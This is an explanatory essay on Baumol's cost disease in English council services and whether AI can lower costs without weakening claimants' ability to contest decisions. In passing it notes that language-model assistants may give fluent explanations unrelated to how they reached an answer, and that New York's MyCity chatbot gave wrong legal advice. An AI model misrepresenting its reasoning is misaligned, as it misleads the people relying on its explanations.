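# Can AI ease the cost disease in public services without degrading accountability?

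## The cost disease, council services and accountable decisions

Public services such as schools, social care and benefit offices run mostly on people's time, and over the long run they tend to become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this the cost disease, or the Baumol effect, after the American economist William Baumol. It affects local councils strongly, and many now hope that artificial intelligence will let them provide the same service with fewer staff hours. Staff spend some of those hours deciding who gets help with the rent, who gets a carer and which family a social worker visits. Earlier automation of welfare decisions harmed many people who had no effective way to object. Besides whether AI can save money, there is therefore the question of whether people can still find out why a decision went against them and get it changed.

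### Why the same care visit costs more

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, sorted economic activities by the role of labour in them. In manufacturing, labour is only a means of making the product. Buyers of an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work it took, so the maker can reduce those hours year after year. In teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product itself. Five horn players need a combined two and a half hours of work to perform a half-hour quintet, and audiences would not welcome an attempt to reduce that time.

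If factory workers produce 2% more each year and earn 2% more, the labour cost of each item stays the same. Teachers' pay has to roughly keep pace, or people stop becoming teachers, but a teacher with a class of thirty still teaches thirty. The cost of a lesson therefore rises 2% a year, or about 80% over thirty years, although nobody has become worse at the job. Baumol derived this from a small two-sector model and then applied it to city budgets, which go largely on schools, police, hospitals, social services and inspection. He expected those budgets to keep rising with or without mismanagement, and he knew that doctors and traffic planners were already using computers.

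Home care is the clearest council example of the cost disease. Carers help older people wash, dress and eat at home, and helping a frail person wash takes about as long as it did decades ago. NICE, which issues health and care guidance in England, sets a minimum of 30 minutes for most visits to older people in its *Quality statement 4*, because a rushed visit can compromise safety and dignity. Meanwhile, carers' wages have risen. *Social care 360*, a running review of the sector by the health think tank The King's Fund, puts median care worker pay in 2024/25 at 23% above its 2015/16 level after inflation. The hourly rate that councils pay outside firms for home care rose 22% over the same years, to £23.56. Staff make up about 75% of a home care firm's costs, so pay and the hourly rate were likely to rise by similar amounts.

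This is not quite a pure case of the cost disease. Care pay rose mainly because the statutory minimum wage rose, and according to the Low Pay Commission's *The National Minimum Wage in 2026* (2026), successive governments deliberately raised that minimum faster than typical pay, towards two-thirds of the median. Part of the 23% therefore comes from a policy of narrowing the gap between the low-paid and everyone else. But a minimum fixed at two-thirds of the median moves with pay in the rest of the economy, so as long as the target stands, the law enforces the link between care pay and pay elsewhere that Baumol attributed to the labour market.

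Councils can resist rising costs by buying shorter visits. The Homecare Association (2016), the trade body for home care firms, cited its own finding that 73% of visits in England in 2012 lasted 30 minutes or less, and 10% lasted 15 minutes or less. Councils can also pay providers too little. The Homecare Association (2026) estimates that a firm in England needed at least £32.14 an hour in 2025/26 to employ carers lawfully and stay in business, while public bodies across the UK paid £24.39 on average. The association has an interest in a high figure, but the gap is large even after a generous discount. Councils can ration care too. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Adult social care finance report, England* (2025) shows that spending on adult social care, adjusted for inflation, fell from £24.7 billion in 2009–10 to £22.8 billion in 2015–16, then rose to £29.4 billion in 2024–25.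 The King's Fund finds that for much of that rise, the extra money went into higher fees rather than care for more people.

Baumol's critics mostly point to quality, since an hour of medical care today achieves more than an hour did in 1967. The think tank IPPR Scotland accepts this but argues, as Baumol did, that anyone worried about the size of the bill needs the figure without the quality adjustment. It also repeats his point that services can become more expensive and still be affordable, because the productivity growth that pushes up carers' wages also makes the country richer. But a council captures little of that growth, and Baumol argued that if it raises taxes too far, firms and better-off residents leave. He concluded that cities needed money from national government.

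### What councils do

English local authorities plan to spend £148.8 billion on services in 2026–27, according to the local government ministry's *Local authority revenue expenditure and financing* (MHCLG, 2026). Education takes 33%, adult social care 19% and children's social care 11%. Excluding police, fire and schools (councils cannot spend school funding on anything else), social care makes up about 59% of the total. The rest goes to services such as roads, public health, waste, homelessness, planning and libraries. Councils also pay out £11.9 billion in Housing Benefit, which helps people on low incomes with rent, and central government refunds most of it.

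These budgets pay for roughly three kinds of work. Some is physical or personal, such as washing someone, emptying bins, mending a road or sitting with a frightened child. Some is judgement, such as deciding whether a child is safe at home or whether someone's difficulties are serious enough to entitle them to care. Much of it is paperwork, such as case notes, forms, letters, minutes and checking records against each other. Most jobs mix the three. A social worker may spend the morning with a family, make a hard decision at midday and spend the afternoon writing it up. Software can do some of the writing up and may inform the decision.

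Software can directly affect only a small part of what councils spend on adult social care. Of the £29.4 billion spent in 2024/25, the King's Fund attributes £2.4 billion to activities such as assessment and safeguarding and £1.4 billion to commissioning and service delivery. Together these make up 13% of the total, and some of that pays for conversations in people's homes. If AI halved the whole 13%, the bill would fall by about 6.5%. The saving could be larger, because care firms have paperwork of their own and better assessments might change how much care a council buys. Still, the estimate suggests that AI will bring larger percentage savings in services that consist mostly of processing, such as benefits.

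*Working time in the public sector* (Nguyen, 2025) describes a pilot time-diary study in which 1,915 British public sector workers each recorded two days for the Office for National Statistics. Record-keeping took from 2.5% of working hours among secondary school staff to over 15% in prisons, probation and the courts. Workers felt that 41% of the time they spent on forms was too long, but that over 18% of the time they spent on reports was too short. Some of the hours that AI frees would therefore go into doing the remaining paperwork properly.

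### Four kinds of system

People use "AI" to refer to very different kinds of software. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 highly cited papers and found that 31% used one type of system to motivate the research but studied another. They propose five classes of system, but four groups are enough for council work.

In the oldest approach, programmers write the policy into code as fixed rules, such as paying a set amount to anyone whose income is below a certain line. Florida and Texas run benefit platforms of this sort. An expert can trace how such a system reached a result, and the American failures typically came from wrongly coded rules. Correctly coded rules can also do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine one that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, which might exclude women on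 maternity leave.

A risk score is a number predicting how likely a case is to involve fraud, harm or error, and officials use it to choose which cases get attention. The scores discussed here use formulas derived from past cases. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using logistic regression, a statistical method whose weights an auditor can read. Other models are so complex that even experts cannot follow their workings and can only test them by feeding in cases and checking the results. Any explanation of a single result is therefore an approximation, and Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this leaves citizens without the means to dispute the result.

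Language-model assistants are general-purpose systems that technology companies train on vast amounts of text. Staff can ask them in ordinary language to do tasks such as summarising a case file or drafting a letter. They are easy to adopt, but people can easily trust them too much. New York City's MyCity chatbot, for example, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A subtler problem is that an assistant asked to explain an answer will give fluent reasons that may have had nothing to do with how it produced the answer.

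AI agents are language-model systems that use tools to carry out several steps with some autonomy, such as looking up a record, filling in a form and sending it. Estonia is rebuilding its government chatbot, Bürokratt, to work this way. Residents can also use agents, which may save them effort and send councils far more claims than they handle today.

None of this determines whether an official or a system makes the decision. In decision support, a system informs an official, who formally makes the decision. An automated decision about a person is one with no meaningful human involvement. The distinction doesn't depend on the type of software, since a fixed rule can be used to advise and a language model to decide. Having an official in the process isn't enough either, because one who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day without opening a file is in effect making automated decisions.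 Meaningful human review requires an official with the authority, time and information to overrule the system.

### One claim, from application to appeal

Take an invented claimant, a retired woman who rents a flat and asks her council for Housing Benefit.

The claimant starts with a form about her income, savings, rent and household. She also has to find out that the benefit exists, gather the papers and do it again whenever something changes. Scholars call the effort of learning about, applying for and keeping a service or benefit "administrative burden". Because she does this work herself, it never appears in the council's unit cost (what the council spends to decide one claim). An assistant that answers her questions could reduce this burden, while a clumsy online form saves the council time but takes more of hers.

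Staff then check the evidence, which is her bank statements, tenancy agreement and pension. A language model can extract the figures from scanned documents, a fixed rule can compare them with government records, and a risk score can put her on the list for extra checks. Nobody would call these steps decisions, but one misread figure affects everything that follows, and extra checks can delay her money for weeks.

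Part of the decision is arithmetic, which fixed rules handle well. Other parts require an official to weigh the facts, perhaps with a model's recommendation on the screen. For example, the official may have to decide whether the man who stays four nights a week is the claimant's partner, or whether her tenancy is genuine if her landlord is her son.

Then the council sends her a notice with the outcome, the reasons and how to object. A language model could draft a clearer letter than the usual template, but it could also give plausible reasons that nobody relied on in making the decision. If a risk score singled her out earlier, the letter may not mention it.

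She can ask the council for a review, and an official reopens the file. An official who sees only the figures the software extracted, and not the bank statement, will probably repeat the mistake. She can then appeal to an independent tribunal, which can replace the council's decision with its own. Software has its smallest role at that stage, which is to put the papers in order.

### Accountability and contestability

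Much of this literature uses the definition of accountability that the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens kept the definition narrow on purpose, because the word had turned into "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

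Under Bovens's narrow definition, a council that publishes the code of its risk score is transparent, but there is no accountability until a specific person or body examines the code and can act on it. Consulting residents before buying the system does not count either, because accountability concerns what an actor has already done. Bovens also chose "consequences" over "sanctions", partly to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still secure redress. The consequences he lists include the forum's power to block or amend a decision, which matters most to a benefit claimant.

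Contestability is a claimant's practical ability to learn of a decision, see its reasons and evidence, and have it changed. The woman in the flat needs four things to contest a decision. She needs notice, or the time limit for objecting will pass before she knows there is anything to object to. She needs reasons, so that she can tell which fact or rule to dispute. She needs access to the evidence, because she cannot show that a £900 deposit was an insurance payout until she learns that the council counted it as income. Finally, she needs a reviewer who can change the outcome, without which the other three do little for her.

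A council can be accountable to its auditor without letting claimants contest its decisions, and vice versa. It might satisfy its auditor that 98% of its decisions are right but give the people in the other 2% no way to challenge theirs. Or tribunals might correct case after case without anyone asking why the software keeps misreading the same bank's statements.

### Wrongly refusing and wrongly paying

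A benefit decision can wrongly refuse or underpay someone who qualifies, or pay someone who does not. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but with the same information a council can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 claims are invalid. A strict screening rule might pay 10 invalid claims and refuse 60 valid ones, while a looser rule might pay 30 invalid claims and refuse 10 valid ones. How many wrong refusals are acceptable to prevent one wrong payment is a political question, but a supplier can easily end up deciding it when setting the threshold.

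Wrong refusals and overpayments also come to light differently. Claimants who are wrongly refused have every reason to complain, if they have the health, time and confidence, but those who are overpaid have none and may not know about the error. They often find out when the council asks for the money back, and by then they have a debt that they may have to contest. The full cost per decision is therefore a better measure than the processing cost alone, because it includes the expected cost of reviewing, correcting and compensating for wrong decisions, whoever bears it.

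Baumol's cost disease also affects the review of disputed cases, which makes it difficult to lower a council's unit cost while preserving notice, reasons, access to the evidence and an effective reviewer. Review is labour-intensive. An official needs about as long to read a file properly as a predecessor did thirty years ago, and earns more for doing it. If software makes the first decision nearly free, review becomes the expensive part of the process, and a council short of money will be tempted to cut it first.

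## Economic theory: what automation can do to the cost of a service

When a council buys software to make a service cheaper, how long the saving lasts depends on how fast pay rises, how quickly the service keeps improving and how much of the work still needs a person. It also depends on how often the software gets a case wrong, because someone has to bear the cost of the mistakes.

### Baumol's two sectors

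To simplify the algebra, Baumol ignored every cost except labour and split the economy into two sectors that pay the same wage. An hour of work produces a little more every year in the "progressive" sector, but always the same amount in what economists now call the "stagnant" sector.

The cost of one unit is then the hourly wage divided by the number of units produced in an hour. An official who earns £20 an hour and spends two hours on a claim produces half a claim an hour, so the claim costs £40. Unit cost grows at roughly the rate of wage growth minus productivity growth, so lessons become more expensive while factory goods do not, because productivity grows more slowly in teaching than in manufacturing.

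Both sectors pay the same wage, so the relative cost of the service grows at the difference between their productivity growth rates. Baumol pointed out that this holds whether or not pay keeps up with productivity. If all wages stood still, washing machines would become cheaper each year and home care visits would not, so a visit would still cost more and more relative to a washing machine. A council could avoid this only by holding down its own workers' pay while everyone else's rose, which Baumol thought very unlikely.

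Baumol treated the split as a matter of degree, and most real services do improve a little. Suppose pay rises 2% a year after inflation and a service's productivity rises 0.5%. (These figures are illustrative, and productivity growth in public services is hard to measure.) The real unit cost then rises about 1.5% a year. A claim that costs £100 to decide today would cost £116 in ten years and £156 in thirty.

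### One-off savings and lasting ones

Suppose that new software cuts the cost of that claim by 10%, to £90, and that the cost then rises at the same rate as before. It is back at £100 after about seven years. The software is still worth having, because the claim would by then have cost £111 without it. But a finance director who needs the budget to stay flat has to find another 10% saving. On the same assumptions, a one-off saving of 30% would keep the cost below £100 for about 24 years.

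A lasting increase in productivity growth saves much less at first. If the service's productivity grew 1% a year instead of 0.5%, the claim would be only about 5% cheaper after ten years than it would otherwise be. It would take 21 years to match the one-off saving of 10%, but the saving would keep growing after that. A six-month pilot can measure a one-off saving, but it can't show whether productivity has started to grow faster.

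Baumol thought labour-intensive services could make only one-off productivity gains, as when self-service, supermarkets and ready-wrapped goods let shop staff serve more customers. He called efforts to offset rising costs "merely palliatives" in the long run. He seems to have been wrong about shops. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew 1.7% a year in American retail between 1987 and 2017, the same rate as in car making. Baumol had argued that an activity's technology largely determines which sector it belongs to, but that technology can evidently change.

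That gives some hope for work such as deciding benefit claims, which is largely information handling, but less for washing a frail person. The shop example is also a warning, because self-service raises recorded productivity partly by moving work from staff to customers, much as a clumsy online form moves it to claimants.

### The tasks that remain

Baumol's model treats each service as a single activity, but software usually takes over some tasks within a service and leaves others. Suppose a care assessment costs £100, of which £60 pays for paperwork and £40 for talking to the person and deciding what help they need. Pay again rises 2% a year. Software makes staff 5% more productive at paperwork every year, indefinitely, while the conversation and the decision still take the same amount of time.

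| Year | Paperwork | Conversation and decision | Total | Share for conversation and decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £60 | £40 | £100 | 40% |
| 10 | £45 | £49 | £94 | 52% |
| 20 | £34 | £59 | £93 | 64% |
| 30 | £25 | £72 | £98 | 74% |
| 40 | £19 | £88 | £107 | 82% |

The total falls for about 16 years, then rises, and passes £100 again after 33 years. The software keeps improving at the same pace, but the paperwork becomes too small a share of the cost for the improvement to matter much.

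In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the same logic to a whole economy. They treat AI as the latest stage of two centuries of automation and argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on tasks that are essential and hard to improve, which economists call "weak links".

How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is 1 or higher, unlimited amounts of one task can produce unlimited output. Below 1, the scarce tasks hold everything back. No quantity of perfectly typed case notes makes up for a missing decision, so a value well below 1 seems right for most council work. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the American economy. They then ask what would happen if machines did some tasks in unlimited quantities at no cost. If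 those tasks account for a share *s* of total costs and the elasticity is *σ*, output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI did all the thinking work people are paid for, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of the economy, output would rise by a little under 20%. That result is sensitive to the elasticity of substitution. At 0.5, the gain would be 50%.

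The formula also holds the amount of all other work fixed. A council can do better by moving the freed staff to the remaining tasks. In the care assessment example, if the paperwork cost nothing, the unit cost would fall from £100 to £40, a cashable saving, provided that the staff who did the paperwork either carry out more assessments or leave the payroll. If they spend those hours on other work, the council still pays the full £100 for each assessment.

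Historical data offer some evidence of weak links. Computing power has grown enormously, yet Jones and Tonetti show that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect if computers cannot easily replace the other things a business needs. They also estimate that if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for additional tasks, at least 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have occurred.

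The 87% figure is shaky. Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary, and they estimated which tasks businesses had automated in each decade by asking ChatGPT. If the true pace of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would drop from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The general point that lasting growth came from giving machines more and more kinds of work doesn't depend on the exact number.

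### What a lasting cure would take

In the model by Aghion and colleagues, one route to steady growth is for machines to take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The equivalent for a public service is a steady yearly cut in staff time per case. If pay rises 2% a year, staff time per case has to fall by about 2% a year to keep the unit cost level. Once software does all the paperwork, that reduction has to come out of the time spent on the conversation and the decision. After thirty years, a 40-minute conversation would have to shrink to 22 minutes, and a 30-minute home care visit to about 17. Unless machines can take over some of the washing and dressing, this is the same shorter visit that councils already buy.

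Other parts of a service can also hold it back. van Ark, Hoskins and Jörden (2023), in *Public Sector Productivity*, recommend investment at every step of the delivery chain. The economics editor Timothy Taylor writes in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that organisational and political change can be a weak link. In a council, the weak link might be a contract with years left to run, or case records that two departments keep in incompatible systems.

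Automating some of a job's tasks, even three-quarters of them, can also raise the pay of the people who do the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had suggested that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans. If AI raised social workers' pay in the same way, part of the saving would go into their salaries, which might help councils recruit but would not reduce the bill.

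*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) traces much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to disagreement about how long weak links will last. Jones and Tonetti's results vary widely with how fast machines improve. If machines improve at the pace typical of American business since 1950, average income in 2060 is only 13% above its existing trend. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and explodes before 2060. But if some essential tasks always need people, growth doesn't explode, and eventually falls back to the pace at which people get better at those tasks.

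Some public service tasks may always need people because the law requires it. If a claimant has a right to a review by an official, the official's time remains a cost even when software could decide the claim just as well. Councils and parliaments can remove that bottleneck by abolishing the right. That would count as a productivity gain in all of these models, because none of them includes the value of being able to object.

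### If AI helps other industries more

Faster productivity growth in the rest of the economy makes the cost disease worse. Suppose that AI doubles productivity growth both in the service, from 0.5% to 1% a year, and in the rest of the economy, from 2% to 4%, and that pay in the service keeps pace with productivity in the rest of the economy. The service's real unit cost then rises about 3% a year instead of 1.5%, which cancels out a one-off saving of 10% in less than four years instead of seven. To hold cost growth at 1.5%, the service would have to raise its productivity by about 2.5% a year, five times its old rate.

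This assumes that workers share in the gains, which they may not. Jones expects pay to fall in occupations where AI can do every task, and gives Uber drivers as an example. If many people lost such jobs and applied to become carers, councils could hire carers for less, and the cost disease would ease because workers were worse off. In Britain, the minimum wage target of two-thirds of median pay would limit how far carers' pay fell relative to everyone else's, though the median could stagnate. Councils would also have to help more people who were out of work.

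### What a richer country can afford

In his 2012 book, which IPPR Scotland quotes, Baumol warned that people might lose vital services "because they appear to be unaffordable, when in fact they are not". His 1967 model shows why such services can remain affordable. Suppose 20 of every 100 workers provide services and 80 make goods, and productivity grows 2% a year in goods but not at all in services. After thirty years, the same 20 workers provide the same services and the other 80 make 81% more goods. The services have become much more expensive relative to goods, but the country can still afford them without giving up any of the goods it had before.

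The difficulty comes when people want more services as they get richer, or when an ageing population needs more of them. To make services grow as fast as goods, the country has to move workers from goods to services. After thirty years, about 31 of every 100 workers provide services, and people have 56% more of both. They are far better off than before, but if taxes pay for the services, taxes have risen from 20% to 31% of income. Baumol also showed that overall growth slows in such a country, because more and more people work where productivity does not grow.

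If taxpayers refuse, the services themselves have to change. Baumol expected some stagnant services to disappear, some to survive as luxuries and others to be taken over by amateurs. He had theatre and cookery in mind, but the equivalent in social care is a daughter who gives up her job to look after her father, which appears as a saving in the council's budget even though the family bears the cost.

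The evidence is strong that services become relatively expensive when their productivity grows slowly. IPPR Scotland cites the American economist William Nordhaus, who found that for every percentage point by which an industry's productivity growth lagged, its relative prices grew about a point faster. *Productivity growth in Europe*, by Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor, is the most recent European test, which Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute published in January 2026. It compared 16 industries across Europe between 1995 and 2020 and found the same pattern, but a weaker effect. Each extra percentage point of growth in output per hour went with price rises about 0.2 points lower in the full sample and 0.4 points lower in a group of six countries that included Germany, France and the UK. Noisy data may partly explain why the effect is weaker, particularly for public services,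 where Hennessy and colleagues warn that measurement problems could be substantial.

Whether the cost disease slows the whole economy is less clear. Hennessy and colleagues found that it hardly slowed growth, because the output of fast-improving industries expanded enough to make up for the slow ones. When they recalculated growth with every industry fixed at its 1995 size, the result barely changed. But Duernecker, an economist at Goethe University, finds that the shift to services since the 1970s has strongly reduced productivity growth in most European countries. The longer period may explain part of the difference, since Hennessy and colleagues saw only limited changes in the mix of industries after 1995. The finding on prices matters more for a council, because a council captures little of the country's growth.

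### The full cost of a decision

So far, a cheaper decision has counted as a saving even if it was wrong. The full cost per decision corrects for that, and it can be written as a formula:

full cost per decision = processing cost + (error rate × cost of putting an error right)

The cost of putting an error right includes review, correction, compensation and the claimant's own losses, such as days spent on the phone or interest on money borrowed to pay the rent. If nobody corrects the error, the claimant still bears a loss, which the example below treats as equally large for simplicity.

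Suppose an official's decision on a claim costs £50 and is wrong 3% of the time, while an automated system's decision costs £15 and is wrong 13% of the time. If each error costs £400, the average cost per claim is £62 for the official and £67 for the system. In this invented example, automation cuts processing costs by 70% but raises the total cost.

| Per decision | Manual | Automated |
|---|---|---|
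| Processing cost | £50 | £15 |
| Expected cost of errors | £12 | £52 |
| Full cost | £62 | £67 |
| Cost to the agency if a third of those wronged appeal | £54 | £32 |
| Cost left with claimants | £8 | £35 |

The automated system breaks even at an error rate of 11.75%, where 15 + 0.1175 × 400 = 62. If it were as accurate as the officials, its full cost would be £27, less than half that of the manual process. The break-even rate falls sharply as errors become more expensive. At £100 an error, the system could get 38% of cases wrong and still break even, but at £1,000 it could get only 6.5% wrong. Software that makes sense for issuing parking permits may therefore be a bad choice for Housing Benefit, where someone can lose their home because of an error.

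The same formula shows when human review is worth its cost. If an official checks each automated decision at a cost of £20, the check pays for itself only if it removes at least five errors per hundred decisions. If the official removes half of the 13 errors, the full cost falls to £61, £1 less than the manual process. If the official approves every decision, it rises to £87.

The cost disease gradually shifts this comparison in favour of automation. This calculation assumes that the costs of manual processing and of correcting errors both rise with pay, at 1.5% a year after productivity gains, and that the software still costs £15. The full costs of the two methods then become equal after about 27 years, even if the software never becomes more accurate. At that point both methods cost £93, of which errors account for £78 in the automated system.

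The agency making the decision does not see most of this. If only a third of the people it wrongs appeal, all of them win and the agency pays the full cost of their cases, its books show about £54 for a manual decision and £32 for an automated one. The automated system looks 40% cheaper, although its full cost is higher. The agency's books would show that automation costs more only if at least seven in eight of the people wronged appealed. If cheaper decisions also attract more claims, the costs left with claimants grow with the number of cases.

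Automation also increases what an agency can gain by discouraging appeals. If the share of wronged people who appeal falls from a third to a tenth, an agency making 100,000 decisions a year saves £280,000 under the manual process and £1.2 million under the automated one, or about £3 and £12 per decision. A vague refusal letter or a short deadline can reduce appeals even if nobody at the agency intends it, and a manager who looks only at the agency's own costs will have little reason to change either.

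## Productivity statistics and the record of digital government

An agency's accounts leave out much of the losses its mistakes cause other people, and so do national productivity statistics. Britain puts unusual effort into these statistics, and its figures go back to 1997. They cover much of the period in which departments moved from paper files to websites, so they are a natural place to look for software's effect on the cost of public services.

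### How statisticians count a public service

Public service productivity is the volume of services delivered divided by the volume of staff, goods and capital used. The inputs are easier to measure than the services. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) counts staff where it can. Elsewhere it adjusts spending for pay and price rises, so that a pay award isn't counted as an increase in staff.

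Output is harder to measure, because a service such as deciding a benefit claim has no market price to show what it is worth. For about eighty years, most statisticians avoided the problem by assuming that output equalled inputs. If a council hired 5% more social workers, the figures recorded 5% more social work, so measured productivity could neither rise nor fall. Most of the world still did this when the political scientist Patrick Dunleavy described the practice in a chapter of *Managing Under Austerity, Delivering Under Pressure* (2015).

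A 2005 review by the economist Tony Atkinson recommended counting activities instead and weighting each by its cost. If a new claim costs £50 to decide and a change of address costs £5, one extra claim adds as much to output as ten extra address changes. The weights stand in for value, which nobody can measure well, so an expensive activity adds a lot to measured output even if it does little good. The ONS measured 61.9% of public service output directly for 2023, according to its annual article of March 2026. For most of the rest, including defence, housing and environmental protection, it still assumes that output equals inputs.

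The ONS also adjusts the output of some services for quality, which can turn a rise in output into a fall. In 2023 the combined output of the courts, prisons, probation and fire services rose by 2.9% before this adjustment. But court delays lengthened, reoffending rose and prisons became more violent. After the adjustment, output fell by 4.7% and productivity by 9.1%.

Without a good adjustment for quality, a faster but worse service registers as a productivity gain. Suppose a benefits office spends £1 million a year deciding 20,000 claims and gets 3% of them wrong. New software lets the same staff decide 24,000 claims on the same budget, but they get 13% wrong. As in the earlier example, each error costs £400, whoever bears the cost.

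| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | 20,000 | 24,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 600 | 3,120 |
| Productivity, counting all decisions | 100 | 120 |
| Productivity, counting only correct decisions | 100 | 108 |
| Full cost per decision | £62 | £94 |

Even the stricter count shows an 8% improvement, while the full cost of a decision rises by half. Leaving out wrong decisions values them at zero, but a wrong refusal harms someone who can't pay the rent. Repeat work makes the distortion larger. Dunleavy gives the example of a hospital that discharges a patient too early, readmits them and records two treatments, where a better hospital records one. Similarly, a claimant who has to reapply after a wrong refusal can count as two claims.

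For social security administration, the ONS bases its quality adjustment on fraud and error rates in benefits that the Department for Work and Pensions runs. Those statistics no longer include underpayments caused by claimants' own mistakes. If a confusing online form led thousands of people to claim less than they were due, measured quality would not fall.

### Growth since 1997

Public service productivity grew by 0.3% in the year to June 2026, according to the ONS quarterly bulletin of 6 November 2026. Output rose by 2.0% and inputs by 1.6%. Provisional annual growth was 0.7% in 2024 and 0.5% in 2025, which left productivity in 2025 still 2.9% below its 2019 level.

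These estimates are too uncertain to show whether productivity rose. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1% to 2.4% for 2024 and from −1.9% to 2.9% for 2025. The ONS builds the intervals from past gaps between its quick quarterly method and its fuller annual one, so they indicate how far it may revise the figures. Three months earlier, it had estimated 2025 growth at 0.9%. It cut that estimate to 0.5% partly because of new spending data and partly because it changed how it treats the price of social care that government buys from independent providers.

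The intervals don't account for changes in quality since 2023. Data on quality arrive about two years late, so the ONS holds quality at its 2023 level in all later estimates. In 2023, the quality adjustment raised growth from 1.0% to 1.4%. Published growth is too high if services have become quicker and worse since then, and too low if they have become better.

The long-run average depends heavily on the years chosen. In *Productivity of tax collection in the UK, 1850 to 2019* (2024), the economist Josh Martin gave the rates for 1997 to 2019 as a comparison for his own work on tax. The ONS has since improved its methods and revised the series.

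| Period | Average growth a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2007 | 0.0% | Martin, from older ONS data |
| 2007–2019 | 0.4% | Martin, from older ONS data |
| 1997–2019 | 0.2% | Martin, from older ONS data |
| Decade to 2019 | 0.7% | ONS, current data |
| 2019–2025 | −0.5% | Calculated from the ONS level for 2025 |

In the first ten years, governments spent billions more on public services, but output grew only as fast as inputs. Productivity grew later, during a period of spending cuts. The Productivity Institute (2023) judges that cost-cutting raised productivity in the short term but will yield less as demand and costs rise. During the pandemic, inputs rose and output fell sharply, and healthcare productivity fell by 23.7% in 2020. Average productivity growth is therefore strong when measured from 2020 but negative when measured from 2019.

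The cost disease depends on how far productivity growth in public services lags behind the rest of the economy, and after 2007 it didn't lag. Martin estimates that total factor productivity in the whole economy grew 1.7% a year from 1997 to 2007 but only 0.1% a year from 2007 to 2019, below the 0.4% for public services. The ONS warns that the two measures are not directly comparable, but the gap seems to have closed mainly because the rest of the economy stalled, which also left less money to pay for services.

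### What the figures say about councils

None of the eleven service areas in the ONS statistics is local government. The nearest are adult social care, which the ONS measures badly, and children's social care. The ONS directly counts only 37% of the UK's adult social care output, compared with 71% for children's social care. For adult social care in England, it has counted only residential and nursing care since 2014–15, when a change in data collection removed home care, day care and assessments of need from the index. Council Tax collection is outside the tax statistics, and housing, recreation and environmental services fall into the group where productivity growth is zero by definition.

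The estimates that do exist can change sharply between publications. Farias Arias, an economist who works on the statistics, showed adult social care productivity 4.1% higher in 2022 than in 2019 (Farias Arias (2025), in *Managing demand and productivity*). Later slides from APSE, a network of councils, put it 7.8% below 2019 (*Public Service Productivity, UK, 1997 to 2024*). The slides label the comparison year 2024, but the figures match the ONS results for 2023. The ONS had found problems in its UK data for 2023 and assumed that the quantity of care grew at the same rate as inputs that year, so only a change in quality could alter measured productivity. Unless quality fell sharply that year, most of the difference of about twelve points must come from revisions to earlier years. The estimates for children's social care changed less, from 5.0% below 2019 in the first set of figures to 6.0%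 below in the second.

A council therefore can't learn from these figures whether its own care service is becoming more productive.

### Three departments and their computers

Productivity series for single agencies are more informative. Dunleavy and Leandro Carrera spent five years building them for large British departments (*Growing the Productivity of Government Services*, 2013). A country has only one tax office, so they compared each agency with itself over time. They chose agencies with fairly standard work, weighted each output by its administrative cost, divided the total by inputs, and traced every rise and fall to particular decisions. They gave no credit for merely moving forms online, reasoning that the rest of society was doing the same.

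Customs did best. Dunleavy describes a roughly threefold rise in its productivity between 1997 and 2008. In the mid-1990s the agency had introduced a computer system to track imports and exports. It had also begun choosing which containers to open based on risk and intelligence, instead of opening every twentieth or fiftieth one. Staff numbers stayed level until 2005 while trade boomed. Output here is the volume of trade to be checked, which customs officers don't control, so the boom itself raised measured productivity. The measure also wouldn't fall if more smuggled goods got through.

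Productivity grew more slowly in tax. Martin reports that the preferred measure in this research, based on tax returns processed, grew by about 4% a year between 1997 and 2007, while a measure based on money collected grew by only 1.5%. Carrera, Dunleavy and Bastow (2009), in *Understanding productivity trends in UK tax collection*, found that productivity fell during the reorganisation of the early 2000s and then recovered. Online filing spread, the two tax agencies merged into HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), and staff numbers fell from about 115,000 to about 70,000. By 2011 the department was leaving 44% of its phone calls unanswered. An index of tax returns processed doesn't count unanswered calls, so it misses this burden on taxpayers.

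Dunleavy and Carrera found that productivity in social security was almost the same in 2008 as in 1988. It rose slowly under Conservative governments, which invested little in the system, and fell when Labour merged agencies, added benefits and raised spending on IT and consultants from £94 million to £306 million in two years. Parliament passed 32 social security Acts over the two decades, each requiring new procedures. The figures for the first decade are rougher because they count caseloads but not new claims, though they closely track the later series where the two overlap.

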